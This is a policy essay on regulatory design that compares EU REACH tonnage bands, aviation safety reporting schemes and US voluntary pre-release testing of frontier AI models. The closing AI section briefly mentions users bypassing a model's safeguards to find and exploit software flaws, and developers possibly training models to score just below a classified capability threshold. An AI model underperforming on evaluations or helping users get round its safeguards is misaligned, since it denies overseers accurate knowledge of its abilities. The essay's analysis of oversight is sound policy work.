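Before REACH, the EU had separate testing requirements for new chemicals and those already on the market, according to a 2002 European Parliament summary. A 1993 regulation required public authorities to assess the older chemicals, and they worked slowly through a priority list. Manufacturers could avoid the tests for new chemicals by continuing to use old ones, even if the new ones were safer. In November 2001 Parliament voted 242 to 196 for a single system. The European Parliament's *Human health, environment, sustainable development* (2001) calls the existing legislation "cumbersome and ineffective".

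REACH, the European chemicals regulation, made companies responsible for providing safety data on their chemicals. Its Article 5 is titled "No data, no market", and lawyers describe the change as a reversal of the burden of proof. American regulators at the time had to justify a test before they could require it, so companies gained from every delay.

The reversal is only partial. A company has to supply data, but for most chemicals it does not have to prove safety. Officials who want to restrict a chemical must first assess its risks. The exception is certain uses of the most worrying chemicals, which REACH calls substances of very high concern. For these, the company has to apply for permission and justify the use.

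The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) normally has three weeks to check that a registration is complete. Under the regulation, this check does not cover data quality. If the company hears nothing in that time, it can go ahead. Poor data therefore does not automatically keep a chemical off the market under REACH, although a missing registration does.

Companies that make the same chemical normally submit most of their data together, through one lead company. They share the costs, and for 12 years a company that paid for a study can claim compensation from others that use it later. These rules address the free riding that American manufacturers complained of in the High Production Volume Challenge. A company can file separately if joint filing would cost it too much or expose its secrets, or if it disagrees with the lead company's choice of data.

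### Three chemicals in the bands

REACH has four bands, and the requirements add up as a company moves from one to the next.

| Tonnes a year per company | What the company must supply | Start of duty for chemicals already on the market |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Physical and chemical properties and information on exposure; basic toxicity data as well if the chemical is new or a priority | June 2018 |
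| 10 to 100 | Basic data on toxicity and environmental effects, a second set of tests and a chemical safety report | June 2018 |
| 100 to 1,000 | All of the above, plus proposals for longer and more expensive tests | June 2013 |
| 1,000 or more | All of the above, plus proposals for the most demanding tests | December 2010 |

Companies had to register two groups of chemicals early, by the 2010 deadline, because of their hazards. The rule covered known or probable causes of cancer, genetic mutations or reproductive harm from one tonne upwards, and chemicals very toxic to aquatic life from 100 tonnes upwards.

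Suppose a firm has made the same three chemicals since before 2007: 1,200 tonnes a year of a solvent, 60 tonnes of a pigment and 4 tonnes of an additive. It had to register the solvent by December 2010, with the basic data, a safety report and proposals for the most demanding tests. It had until 2018 to register the other two. For the pigment, it had to submit the first two sets of data and a safety report. For the additive, if it was not a priority, the firm had to describe little more than its physical and chemical properties and how people might come into contact with it.

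If the additive was a known carcinogen, the firm had to register it in 2010, at the same time as the solvent. If the pigment had reached a steady 150 tonnes a year by 2010, its deadline would have moved up to 2013 and the firm would have had to propose longer tests. A firm whose output crosses a tonnage threshold after registration must immediately tell ECHA what further information the firm needs.

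At 100 tonnes and above, the firm proposes the additional tests, and ECHA decides whether they go ahead. If a test involves vertebrate animals, anyone has 45 days to submit relevant data that may make it unnecessary.

### Eleven years of deadlines

The legislators spread registration over time to avoid overloading companies and officials. Because the largest volumes came first, the companies best able to pay had to supply and fund the data on the most widespread chemicals. Smaller companies could then use the studies and procedures that others had already worked out. But a chemical made in small amounts could stay on the market until 2018, more than eleven years after the law passed, without anyone having to file data on it.

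By the last deadline, in 2018, 13,620 companies had registered 21,551 chemicals, according to CHEManager's *Last REACH Registration Period Completed*. They submitted nearly 90,000 registrations, because each company files its own. ECHA's *REACH 2018 registration statistics* (2018) counts 7,462 chemicals, about a third of the total, that companies first registered for the 2018 deadline, all in quantities below 100 tonnes. A law that covered only quantities of 100 tonnes or more would have missed them.

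Small and medium-sized companies made up a quarter of the firms that completed registrations for 2018 and filed 16% of the registrations. The bands seem to have kept most of the work with large companies. But a small firm that stopped making a chemical because it could not afford the tests would not appear in these figures.

Some companies could not get their basic data in time. ECHA and industry had agreed on a list of exceptional circumstances that could justify relief, and ECHA accepted 576 of 672 applications. These companies still had to file on time and got an extension only for the missing information. At the end of August 2018, 477 such files were still incomplete, out of more than 33,000 submitted. An exception this narrow helps firms in real difficulty without moving the deadline for everyone else.

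After leaving the EU, Britain set up its own version of REACH and carried over existing registrations without immediately requiring full data. According to *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)*, from the British regulator HSE, most of the files it had received by the end of 2025 contained little data because transitional rules still applied. HSE completed checks on 13 files for newer chemicals that year. A phase-in works much better when companies gain market access on the same day their data is due, because a company that can already sell without the data has little reason to hurry and an incentive to ask for more time.

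A phase-in also affects the regulator's budget. ECHA collects a fee for each registration, and the European Commission describes the agency's fee income since the 2018 deadline as reduced and unpredictable. The regulator does much of its quality checking after companies register, so a legislature should not rely on registration fees to pay for it.

### What the files contained

In June 2026 ECHA reported on the five years to 2025. *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations* (2026), a summary by the consultancy CIRS Group, mentions substantial non-compliance in many files. ECHA had evaluated more than 10,000 files and issued 1,198 decisions demanding 6,693 further items of information. These figures do not give an overall failure rate, because ECHA chooses which chemicals to examine first. ECHA had checked 34.5% of chemicals above 100 tonnes, twelve years after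 the deadline for that band.

ECHA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows that the agency does few compliance checks relative to the number of files it receives. In 2025 it received 13,978 new registrations and updates and concluded 190 checks, about one for every 74 files. One check can cover data that many companies share, so the ratio understates how much is checked. ECHA had planned 200 checks and blamed the shortfall on changes in staff capacity and computer problems. When a company ignores a decision, ECHA reports the company to the national authorities, which handle enforcement.

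ECHA also complains that companies are slow to update their registrations, in a statement reproduced by Certifico (2026). This weakens the tonnage bands, since a firm whose volume has grown from 60 to 150 tonnes may still be registered at 60.

CIRS Group reports that 32% of the imported mixtures inspectors checked did not comply with the duty to register. The rate for all imports is probably lower, because inspectors pick the shipments they suspect. EU Transition Pathways, an official website, describes 2,603 "targeted controls" in one such inspection project.

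REACH was far better than the American Challenge at getting companies to file, because they could not sell a chemical without registering it. It has been less successful at getting them to file good data, because the penalty for poor data is slow and uncertain. The EU could partly fix this by automatically suspending a registration when the company does not supply missing tests by the deadline.

### The revision that never arrived

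The European Commission had been planning a major revision since 2020. An action plan for the chemicals industry, summarised by the National Law Review, scheduled a narrower, "targeted" proposal for the end of 2025. On 26 September 2025 the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, rejected a first version. In October the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told ministers she had no timeline, according to Agence Europe's *Member States call on European Commission to review REACH regulation*.

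Roswall dropped the proposal on 27 April 2026, saying that companies needed legal certainty. The National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) also cites pressure from member states, notably Germany. Industry associations supported the decision. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* reports that Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, counted 93 Commission meetings with industry and 14 with civil society.

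One of the plans dropped would have made companies register polymers, the long-chain molecules in plastics. REACH exempted polymers in 2006 until officials could find a practical way to select the risky ones, and the exemption is still in place nearly twenty years later. Legislators called it temporary but set no end date, so those who wanted to end it had to reopen the whole law. The Commission can still ask for more data on chemicals made in small quantities, because the data requirements are in annexes that it can amend without a vote of the full Parliament.

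### How thresholds fail

Tonnage may not track risk closely. REACH's bands count a tonne of a chemical the same way whatever its form, but a substance can behave differently as extremely small particles, called nanoforms. CIRS Group reports a severe lack of toxicity data on nanoforms. The bands also count each chemical separately. In The Brussels Times' *EU urged to tackle 'invisible' chemical risks with new regulatory factor* (2026), a group of chemists warns that chemicals within their individual safety limits can together exceed a safe level.

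Firms can also reduce their duties by splitting or relabelling what they do. Fifty importers that each bring in 900 kg of a chemical supply 45 tonnes without registering any of it, while one importer of the same 45 tonnes would have to provide two sets of tests and a safety report. Such splitting can happen without any plan to avoid the law. For the 2018 deadline, 214 companies registered ethanol separately, and firms below a tonne do not appear in the count, which makes deliberate splitting hard to detect. Firms can also label a chemical as an intermediate, meaning one that a factory uses up in making another. An intermediate needs much less data if the manufacturer confirms that it is strictly contained.

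Company size, which affects the registration fee, is another label that firms chose for themselves. They declared their size when they registered, and ECHA checked it later. In 2025 ECHA issued 408 decisions on company size, about a year after registration rather than the two years it had expected. From February 2027 it will check size before registration.

A fixed threshold goes out of date even if nobody tries to get around it, much as the American Challenge's list of chemicals did. If inflation is 3% a year, a revenue threshold of €100 million is worth about €74 million in the original money after ten years, so it covers smaller firms than the legislature intended. Thresholds based on computing power, which some AI laws use, can go out of date much faster.

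### Remedies and their price

Legislators can combine several criteria. REACH did this when it set an early deadline for carcinogens at one tonne, so that firms could not put off dealing with a serious hazard because the volume was small. A duty covers more firms if meeting any one criterion triggers it than if a firm must meet them all. Either way, a firm needs to know more before it can tell whether the duty applies. A hazard test is particularly awkward where the law's purpose is to find out which products are hazardous, and it works best for hazards that officials have already classified.

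They can also let an agency or ministry update the numbers. This avoids reopening the whole law, which the EU found too difficult in 2026. But companies then cannot be sure that this year's requirements will still apply when they finish their tests, and elected members have less say. The National Law Review cites an earlier change of this kind, which added new hazard classes to the EU's labelling rules, as showing how much an amendment to an annex can matter. A statute can limit the uncertainty by fixing how far the numbers may move and how much notice companies get.

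Finally, an agency can designate single cases. ECHA can require a company to register a chemical in its products if it suspects that the chemical escapes, even unintentionally, and poses a risk. This power applies only above one tonne a year. ECHA and national authorities can also demand more information on a chemical that worries them. Designation can cover risks that a general threshold misses, but a firm cannot predict it from its own records, and officials have to justify each case. In 2025 ECHA issued 12 final decisions under its procedure for evaluating individual chemicals. A power used that rarely can cover a few cases that a threshold misses, but most firms will still plan around the published number.

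## Keeping voluntary reports alongside compulsory ones: aviation

A pilot's mistake that harms nobody may leave no record, whereas an inspector can check a chemical company's tonnage against its records. On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines Flight 514 was descending through cloud towards Dulles airport, near Washington, when it hit a mountain 25 nautical miles from the airport, killing all 92 people on board. The NTSB's accident report, *Trans World Airlines, Inc., Boeing 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), gives the probable cause as the crew's decision to descend to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that minimum height applied.

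Another crew had met the same hazard some weeks earlier and survived, but other airlines did not know about it. Safety officials already knew they were missing such warnings. In 1966 Bobbie Allen, who ran the safety bureau of the agency that then investigated American air accidents, complained that after a near disaster there was a live crew to tell the story, "and yet we never opened the book" (quoted in Christensen, *Learning from Incidents*, 2007).

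Werfelman (2024), writing for the Flight Safety Foundation, reports that the crash prompted calls for voluntary, confidential reporting. Like the blackout of 1965, the crash was a focusing event that led to a voluntary scheme. But aviation has since added one compulsory duty after another without closing that scheme.

### Reporting to NASA instead of the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aviation and can fine pilots or suspend their licences. In 1976 it set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which it pays for but does not run. Reports go to the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. FAA Safety Briefing (2010) describes NASA as a non-regulatory third party that removes identifying details before passing reports on.

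Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can all use the system. The reporter's name goes on a detachable strip, which NASA can use to contact the reporter with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the time and sends it back as a receipt. If the FAA learns of the same mistake from someone else and opens a case, the pilot can produce the strip and avoid the penalty.

The protection has conditions. According to NASA (2021), the reporter has to file within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she should have known about it. The violation must be inadvertent, the event must not reveal a lack of competence, and the FAA must not have found the reporter in violation of its rules during the previous five years. If someone reports a crime or an accident, NASA forwards the report with the name still on it.

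NASA (2016) counted 1,369,649 reports in the system's first 40 years, including 92,228 in 2015. By then it had issued more than 6,200 alert messages, about one for every 220 reports, but it has to read every report to find the urgent ones.

People also file reports for reasons other than immunity. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, about 42% of reports do not involve broken rules. Immunity may still matter for the rest, which are more than half.

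### Which reports to compel

American operators must notify the authorities of accidents and certain incidents, and manufacturers must report failures and defects in their products. These events usually leave evidence, such as wreckage, an injured passenger or a repair bill, so officials have some chance of catching a company that fails to report them. But if a pilot misreads an altitude and corrects the mistake, the crew may be the only people who know.

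A duty to report such errors is hard to enforce by itself. Suppose an error carries a $5,000 penalty and there is a 2% chance that anyone else will find out about it. If the law requires a report but offers no protection, a pilot who reports the error pays $5,000, while one who stays silent pays $100 on average, or $500 if concealment carries a further fine of $20,000. The fine for concealment would have to exceed $245,000 before reporting became cheaper. But if the regulator waives the original penalty for anyone who reports, even a small fine for concealment is enough.

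The United States requires reports of accidents but leaves the reporting of most errors voluntary. Denmark went further in 2001 by requiring pilots and air traffic controllers to report errors and protecting those who did.

### Compulsion with immunity in Denmark

Denmark already had a voluntary scheme, and disclosure had badly damaged it. Christensen, a director at the Danish regulator, says that in 1997 the country's freedom of information law forced the regulator to reveal the contents of reports. Airlines and other operators protested, and accident investigators stopped giving the regulator supplementary information. In 1998 the regulator received half as many reports as in 1996.

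In 2000 the chairman of the Danish air traffic controllers' association described the obstacles to reporting in a prime-time television interview. GAIN Working Group E, an aviation safety group that studied the Danish system, credits the interview with helping persuade a parliamentary committee to take up the matter. Parliament voted unanimously to change the law in 2001.

The new system came into force that August. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) explains its three main rules: people must report, the authorities may not disclose what they receive, and nobody can be prosecuted on the basis of their own report. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) adds that people have 72 hours to report and can be fined for failing to do so, and that breaching a reporter's confidentiality is an offence.

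The rules also make it risky to rely on someone else's silence. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller keeps the protection only by reporting it too. When two aircraft come too close, at least three people may know (a pilot in each aircraft and the controller), and each has a reason to report in case one of the others does.

Danish air traffic controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the first year after it. Reports of operational events in flight, which pilots had previously filed under the voluntary scheme, rose by more than 75%.

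Most of the new reports in the controllers' 65-fold increase concerned minor events. Reports of losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. If the true number of these events stayed the same, controllers had previously been reporting about one in three. That is serious under-reporting, but much less than the 65-fold increase would imply.

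The increase also lasted. The regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002 and averaged about 3,700 a year up to March 2007. Danish pilots and controllers were reporting new events each month, whereas there was a backlog of clinical trials to register when the journal editors set their deadline.

At Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, supervisors put the reports in a locked compartment that only the investigators could open. The investigators generally kept working as controllers, which gave them credibility with their colleagues. They had to finish each investigation within 10 weeks, and Naviair briefed controllers twice a year on what it had learned.

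Some of the early reports pointed to a risk of runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it should not be. The regulator started a safety campaign in autumn 2002 and found that the problem mainly involved leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout. Reported incursions in private aviation rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell each year to 9 in 2006. The campaign may have caused the initial rise by teaching pilots what to report. The later fall probably reflected a real drop in incursions, because overall reporting had not fallen sharply, though private pilots may have become less willing to report.

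### Two channels under one European protection

A 2003 directive first required European Union member states to run compulsory reporting systems. It did not require them to accept voluntary reports or to analyse the reports they collected. According to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021), people were still afraid of the consequences of reporting.

Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, provides for both compulsory and voluntary reporting. Aviation professionals must report events on an official list, normally within 72 hours, and may report anything else they consider relevant to safety. The same protection covers both kinds of report, so a pilot who is unsure whether an event is on the list can report it without first working out which rules apply.

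The regulation also adopts a "just culture", in which people face punishment for gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts, but not for honest mistakes. Companies must have internal rules that apply this principle, and each country must name a body to protect people who report.

National authorities and the EU's aviation agency sent just over 200,000 reports to the central European database in 2015 and 291,458 in 2019, an increase of about 45%. Air traffic also grew, but the total exceeded a forecast of what would have happened without the regulation. The Commission, which was evaluating its own law, acknowledged that it could not say whether people were reporting everything they should.

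It also could not easily tell how the two channels had affected each other. Many national authorities encourage companies to send everything and do not record which reports are voluntary. This is convenient for the person reporting, but nobody can tell from the European total whether compulsory reports added to voluntary ones or replaced them. A single form with a box for the type of report would be just as convenient and let authorities count the two types separately.

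Reporters were also less protected in practice than under the regulation. The Commission found that 11 countries had failed to name a body to protect reporters, and began legal proceedings. At an industry workshop, only 4 of 31 participants knew that their country had such a body. Just seven countries had any arrangement between aviation authorities and the courts over the use of reports. In small companies, colleagues can often identify a reporter from the event described, even after the name is removed.

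Reporters also need to know that someone reads what they send. At the same workshop, 23 of 25 participants who answered said it was unclear what happened to a report after it reached the authorities. Naviair's briefings address this with relatively little effort, but an authority that spends most of its time entering reports into a database has little left for feedback.

### Safety management systems

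The American reporting system depends on reports from individuals, whereas a safety management system is a company's formal process for finding hazards, judging how serious they are and checking whether its response works. For example, if several pilots notice that landings at one airport have become harder, they can report it through this process, and managers are required to act.

*Safety Management Systems* (2024), FAA's latest rule on these systems, describes how they became compulsory. FAA began a voluntary pilot project in 2007, mainly for airlines. In 2010 Congress told the agency to require airlines to adopt the systems. FAA issued that rule in 2015, and every airline had complied by 2018.

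The FAA kept a voluntary programme for other companies, and 45 commuter and charter operators had joined by October 2023. NAFA's *FAA Issues SMS Rules for Part 135 Operators* puts the number of such operators at about 1,848, so roughly 2.4% had joined. Some others may have had their own safety management systems, but after more than 15 years few had asked the FAA to check them.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft then crashed, one flown by Lion Air in 2018 and the other by Ethiopian Airlines in 2019. An international review of the aircraft's flight control system recommended that the FAA encourage manufacturers to have a safety function independent of their designers. Congress made safety management systems compulsory for manufacturers through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020.

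The act applies to companies that hold FAA's approval for both the design and the production of an aircraft, engine or propeller. It told FAA to write a rule requiring each of them to:

- adopt a safety management system within four years of the act;
- run a confidential system through which employees can report hazards without fear of reprisal;
- send FAA a summary of those reports twice a year; and
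- adopt a code of ethics stating that safety is the company's highest priority.

FAA published the rule in April 2024 and used its existing powers to cover charter, commuter and air tour operators as well. It cited 215 accidents involving charter and commuter operators from 2015 to 2019, in which 121 people died, and judged with hindsight that a safety management system could have mitigated 35 of the accidents. One commenter objected that none of the cases FAA described proved that a system would have helped a pilot working alone. FAA still applied the rule to these pilots but exempted them from some of its requirements, including employee reporting.

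The code of ethics probably adds the least. A business aviation association told the FAA that a company's highest priority is to stay in business by maximising profit, balanced against suitable control of risk. The FAA kept the required wording but said it created no new standard of care.

The rule took effect on 28 May 2024. Existing manufacturers had six months to submit a plan and have until 28 May 2027 to put it into practice, 29 months later than Congress specified. FAA gave existing charter and air tour operators the same deadline, extending the two years it had proposed to three. Avi-Go's *FAA Part 135 SMS Compliance*, a guide from a company that serves these operators, confirms that joining the voluntary programme does not exempt them. In late 2026, almost six years after the act, most of the companies that FAA covered because of it are still within their preparation period.

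The voluntary programme remains open to companies outside the rule, such as makers of replacement parts. Many airlines already run an Aviation Safety Action Program, under which employees report errors through an agreement with the FAA. The FAA accepts such a programme as meeting the rule's requirement for confidential reporting for the employees it covers.

The rule requires a company to provide a reporting channel but lets employees decide whether to use it. An inspector can easily check that the channel exists and that managers follow up on the reports they receive, but could not check whether every mechanic had reported every doubt.

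### What compulsory sharing leaves out

The 2024 rule also requires a company that finds a hazard to tell any person or company that can fix it and that contributes to the safety of the finder's operations. The FAA gives the example of an air ambulance company that finds a helicopter's ground-warning alarm is sometimes barely audible. The company has to tell the alarm's maker but does not have to tell other helicopter operators that use the same alarm.

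A similar duty in 1974 might have led an airline to warn whoever could correct the approach to Dulles, but it would not have required a warning to Trans World Airlines. The voluntary system can fill this gap because NASA refers urgent information to the FAA and other interested parties, and anyone can search its reports online.

Making a report compulsory can also remove its legal protection from public disclosure. A federal law exempts safety information from release under the Freedom of Information Act if a company gives it to the FAA voluntarily. The FAA warns that this exemption no longer applies once a rule requires the report, although the agency would still remove trade secrets. The manufacturers' summaries are an exception because the law specifically protects them. The FAA decided not to require similar summaries from charter operators and others, partly because the public could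 then request them.

The FAA receives less information than it might because Congress limited confidentiality protection to "voluntary" reports. Anyone drafting new reporting duties, including those in recent AI laws, should check whether existing confidentiality rules will still cover the reports.

### Does compulsion destroy candour?

Several groups that commented on the FAA's rule predicted a "chilling effect", in which employees would report less if a regulator might see even a summary of what they wrote. The FAA replied that the summaries should contain nothing confidential.

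Denmark is the best evidence against the claim that compulsion always reduces candour, since reporting increased sharply after it became compulsory. But Denmark introduced the duty and the immunity together, so we cannot tell how much each contributed to the increase. An earlier change is more informative, because reports halved between 1996 and 1998, when reporting was still voluntary but the regulator could no longer keep reports secret. This is only one country over two years, but it suggests that the risk of exposure deters people from reporting candidly more than a legal duty does.

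New Zealand required people to report accidents and serious incidents but gave them weaker protection. The regulator could not normally use the reports to prosecute, but aviation law still made carelessness an offence. According to GAIN Working Group E, the regulator believed this made many people hesitate to report. The regulator wanted parliament to limit the offence to recklessness.

Counts of reports cannot show whether a system has become safer, because they depend on both how many errors people make and how many they report. Suppose controllers make 100 errors a year and report 20, and after a reform they make 80 and report 60. Reports have tripled although errors have fallen, and someone who saw only the number of reports would probably conclude that the system had become less safe.

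The American figures also depend on who chooses to write to NASA, so a common hazard that pilots find boring may produce fewer reports than a rare one that frightens them. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against treating these reports as a statistically valid sample. They are good evidence that a hazard exists, but not of how often it occurs.

A regulator can learn more from the mix of reports than from the total. *Reporting culture*, guidance from the Finnish regulator Traficom, says that in a healthy system most reports concern minor events. Danish controllers' reports shifted toward minor events after 2001. If a regulator receives only reports of serious events, people are probably not reporting the minor ones.

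Regulators can also compare reports with an independent record. Radar can show when two aircraft came too close (a loss of separation), and flight recorders store what a crew did. If radar shows 50 losses of separation and controllers reported 40 of them, the reporting rate is 80%, and officials can track it from year to year. The comparison works only for events that machines can detect, so it will miss a tired pilot nearly choosing the wrong runway.

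Even complete reports may lack candour. The Commission found that European reports were about 10% more complete after the 2014 regulation, but it measured how many of the required boxes people had filled in. Someone who has to report can give the time, place and aircraft type and leave out the mistake. One reason to prefer confidential reports to anonymous ones is that investigators can go back to the reporter and ask about what is missing.

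### Does protection shield negligence?

Critics can reasonably object that these schemes let careless professionals escape punishment. Lawmakers have answered with exclusions, which differ from one system to another.

| System | Where protection stops |
|---|---|
| US reports to NASA | Deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, lack of competence, or a violation in the previous five years |
| Denmark | Accidents, sabotage, gross negligence, substance abuse, or a report after 72 hours |
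| European Union | Wilful misconduct, or serious disregard of an obvious risk together with a profound failure of professional care |
| New Zealand, as described by GAIN Working Group E | False information, or causing "unnecessary danger" |

The difficult cases lie between an honest slip and recklessness, which means seeing an obvious risk and taking it anyway. In these cases a person may have been negligent, failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Investigators can apply a "substitution test" by asking whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same. If so, punishing the individual will not prevent the next error, and the company should look at its training or equipment. The test can lead investigators to excuse too much when a whole workplace has become careless, so they still have to ask whether the normal practice was safe.

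Each exclusion leaves some negligence protected, so the critics are partly right. But the state gives up less than it appears to, because without protection it would never learn about many of these errors and so could not punish them. According to Moxon, the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol similarly argued that prosecuting controllers produces a "don't get caught" culture with few reports.

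That argument is weaker for events that would have come to light anyway. Accidents are such events, which helps to justify excluding them. As radar and flight recorders detect more errors automatically, immunity for those errors will produce less information, although officials will still need people to explain why the errors happened.

Protection from punishment also does not guarantee that a reporter keeps the same job. Naviair's investigators can tell managers about a controller whose skills have declined, and the company can require retraining or end the controller's certification. These measures are meant to protect passengers, but a controller who loses a career may see little difference between them and punishment. The investigators therefore need to explain this exception before asking anyone to report.

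## Voluntary government access to unreleased AI models

NASA can win pilots' trust partly because it has no power to punish them. In the executive order requesting early access to AI models, the US government similarly assures developers that it is not creating a licensing requirement. Ten days after President Trump signed the order, however, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two of Anthropic's models, and the company took them off the market. Every developer that has volunteered since has known that this could happen again.

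### Pledges and first agreements

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, made eight commitments to the White House, whose *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* presents them as matters of safety, security and trust. They included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and sharing information about risks with governments. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

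The White House's September announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called the pledges a "bridge to government action". The companies said they intended to follow the pledges until regulations on the same issues came into force. The government and the companies therefore expected some form of regulation to replace the pledges, but they set no trigger for it.

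At a summit in Seoul in 2024, governments secured further pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. These mainly commit each developer to writing a framework that explains how it will manage serious risks. By December 2025, twelve companies had published such frameworks, known as frontier safety policies.

Government testers got access to models through separate agreements, which OpenAI and Anthropic had each signed with the US AI Safety Institute by the end of 2024. The agreements gave NIST, the institute's parent agency, access to major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they did not provide for public reporting on the tests or include every frontier developer. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in 2025, but Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to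 let US government test AI models* reports that its main work is still largely evaluating models for risks involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons.

### Scoring the 2023 pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the eight commitments. A company earned a point only if material it had published itself by 31 December 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest.

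The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple came last with 13%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledges suited the first group's existing practices better. Self-selection also complicated the studies of Responsible Care and the 33/50 programme.

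The average also somewhat overstates compliance. Four indicators concerned the labelling of AI-generated images and audio, and companies that produced neither passed automatically. Without those four, the average falls to about 47%. Every company also earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum, because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the US institute. For the pledge closest to pre-deployment access, the researchers looked for evidence that companies had shared non-public information with the government. Only 2 of the 16 companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, qualified, because of their testing agreements.

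Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven scored zero, and the average was 17%. (One passage in the study gives 22.9%, but with eleven zeros and no company above two-thirds, the average cannot exceed 21%.) A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, but the company may still protect its weights, since companies have good reason to keep security measures secret.

The scores probably understate compliance, because the companies had not promised to publish proof of what they did, apart from one commitment on public reporting. The scores also don't show how much the pledges changed, since a company scored a point for anything it would have done anyway. For example, all 16 described their models' capabilities, which helps to sell the models. Wang and colleagues blame the scheme's design, which gave nobody the job of monitoring it. They suggest that companies publish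 a report six months after making such a pledge, listing what they have done about each commitment.

### From Mythos to an executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model much better at hacking than earlier ones. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces that summer's executive order to this announcement.

CAISI signed new testing agreements in May with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. They allow the centre to evaluate models before and after release and to do related research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). At the time, CAISI's director, Chris Fall, had just replaced a former Anthropic researcher who reportedly lost the job after four days.

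Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI czar, raised concerns. He signed a scaled-back version in private on 2 June, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order is Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

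The order gave agencies 60 days to set up the scheme, which works as follows:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development has reached that level.
4. If it has, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
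5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. If the partners then use it for three weeks, the public launch comes more than seven weeks after the government first gets access. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the government's access period.

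The threshold is also unusual because it relies on a classified test, so an AI developer cannot check whether its model meets it without asking officials. A chemical company can work out from its own records whether it has reached a tonnage band. Publishing the tests could show attackers which abilities matter most and let developers train models to score just below the threshold, but secrecy leaves developers dependent on the goodwill of the agency that sets it. The threshold is also based only on hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking, although CAISI's testing includes biological risks.

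The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This denial applies only to that section, and another provision preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but notes how much institutional machinery it creates. Skadden thinks the framework could become the basis for more substantial federal oversight.

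### Eighteen days under export control

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice telling a company that it needs an export licence for something it could previously supply without one. The letter required a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos or a related model, Fable, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that another American company had warned senior officials that users could bypass the models' safeguards to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

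Anthropic could not shut out only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. It publicly disagreed that a "narrow potential jailbreak" justified recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people could use, and warned that applying the same standard to all developers would stop nearly all new releases. But it said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts.

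The letter's reach surprised export lawyers. The Commerce Department often sends such letters to chipmakers, but usually about particular customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. The letter also relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, but applied to foreigners from every country.

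The government did not publish the letter or its reasons. TSA's pipeline directives were also emergency measures, but a board had to ratify them within 90 days, and the public record showed other companies which security failures TSA wanted to prevent. Just Security suggested that Commerce publish guidance on the threat and on how a company could resolve it.

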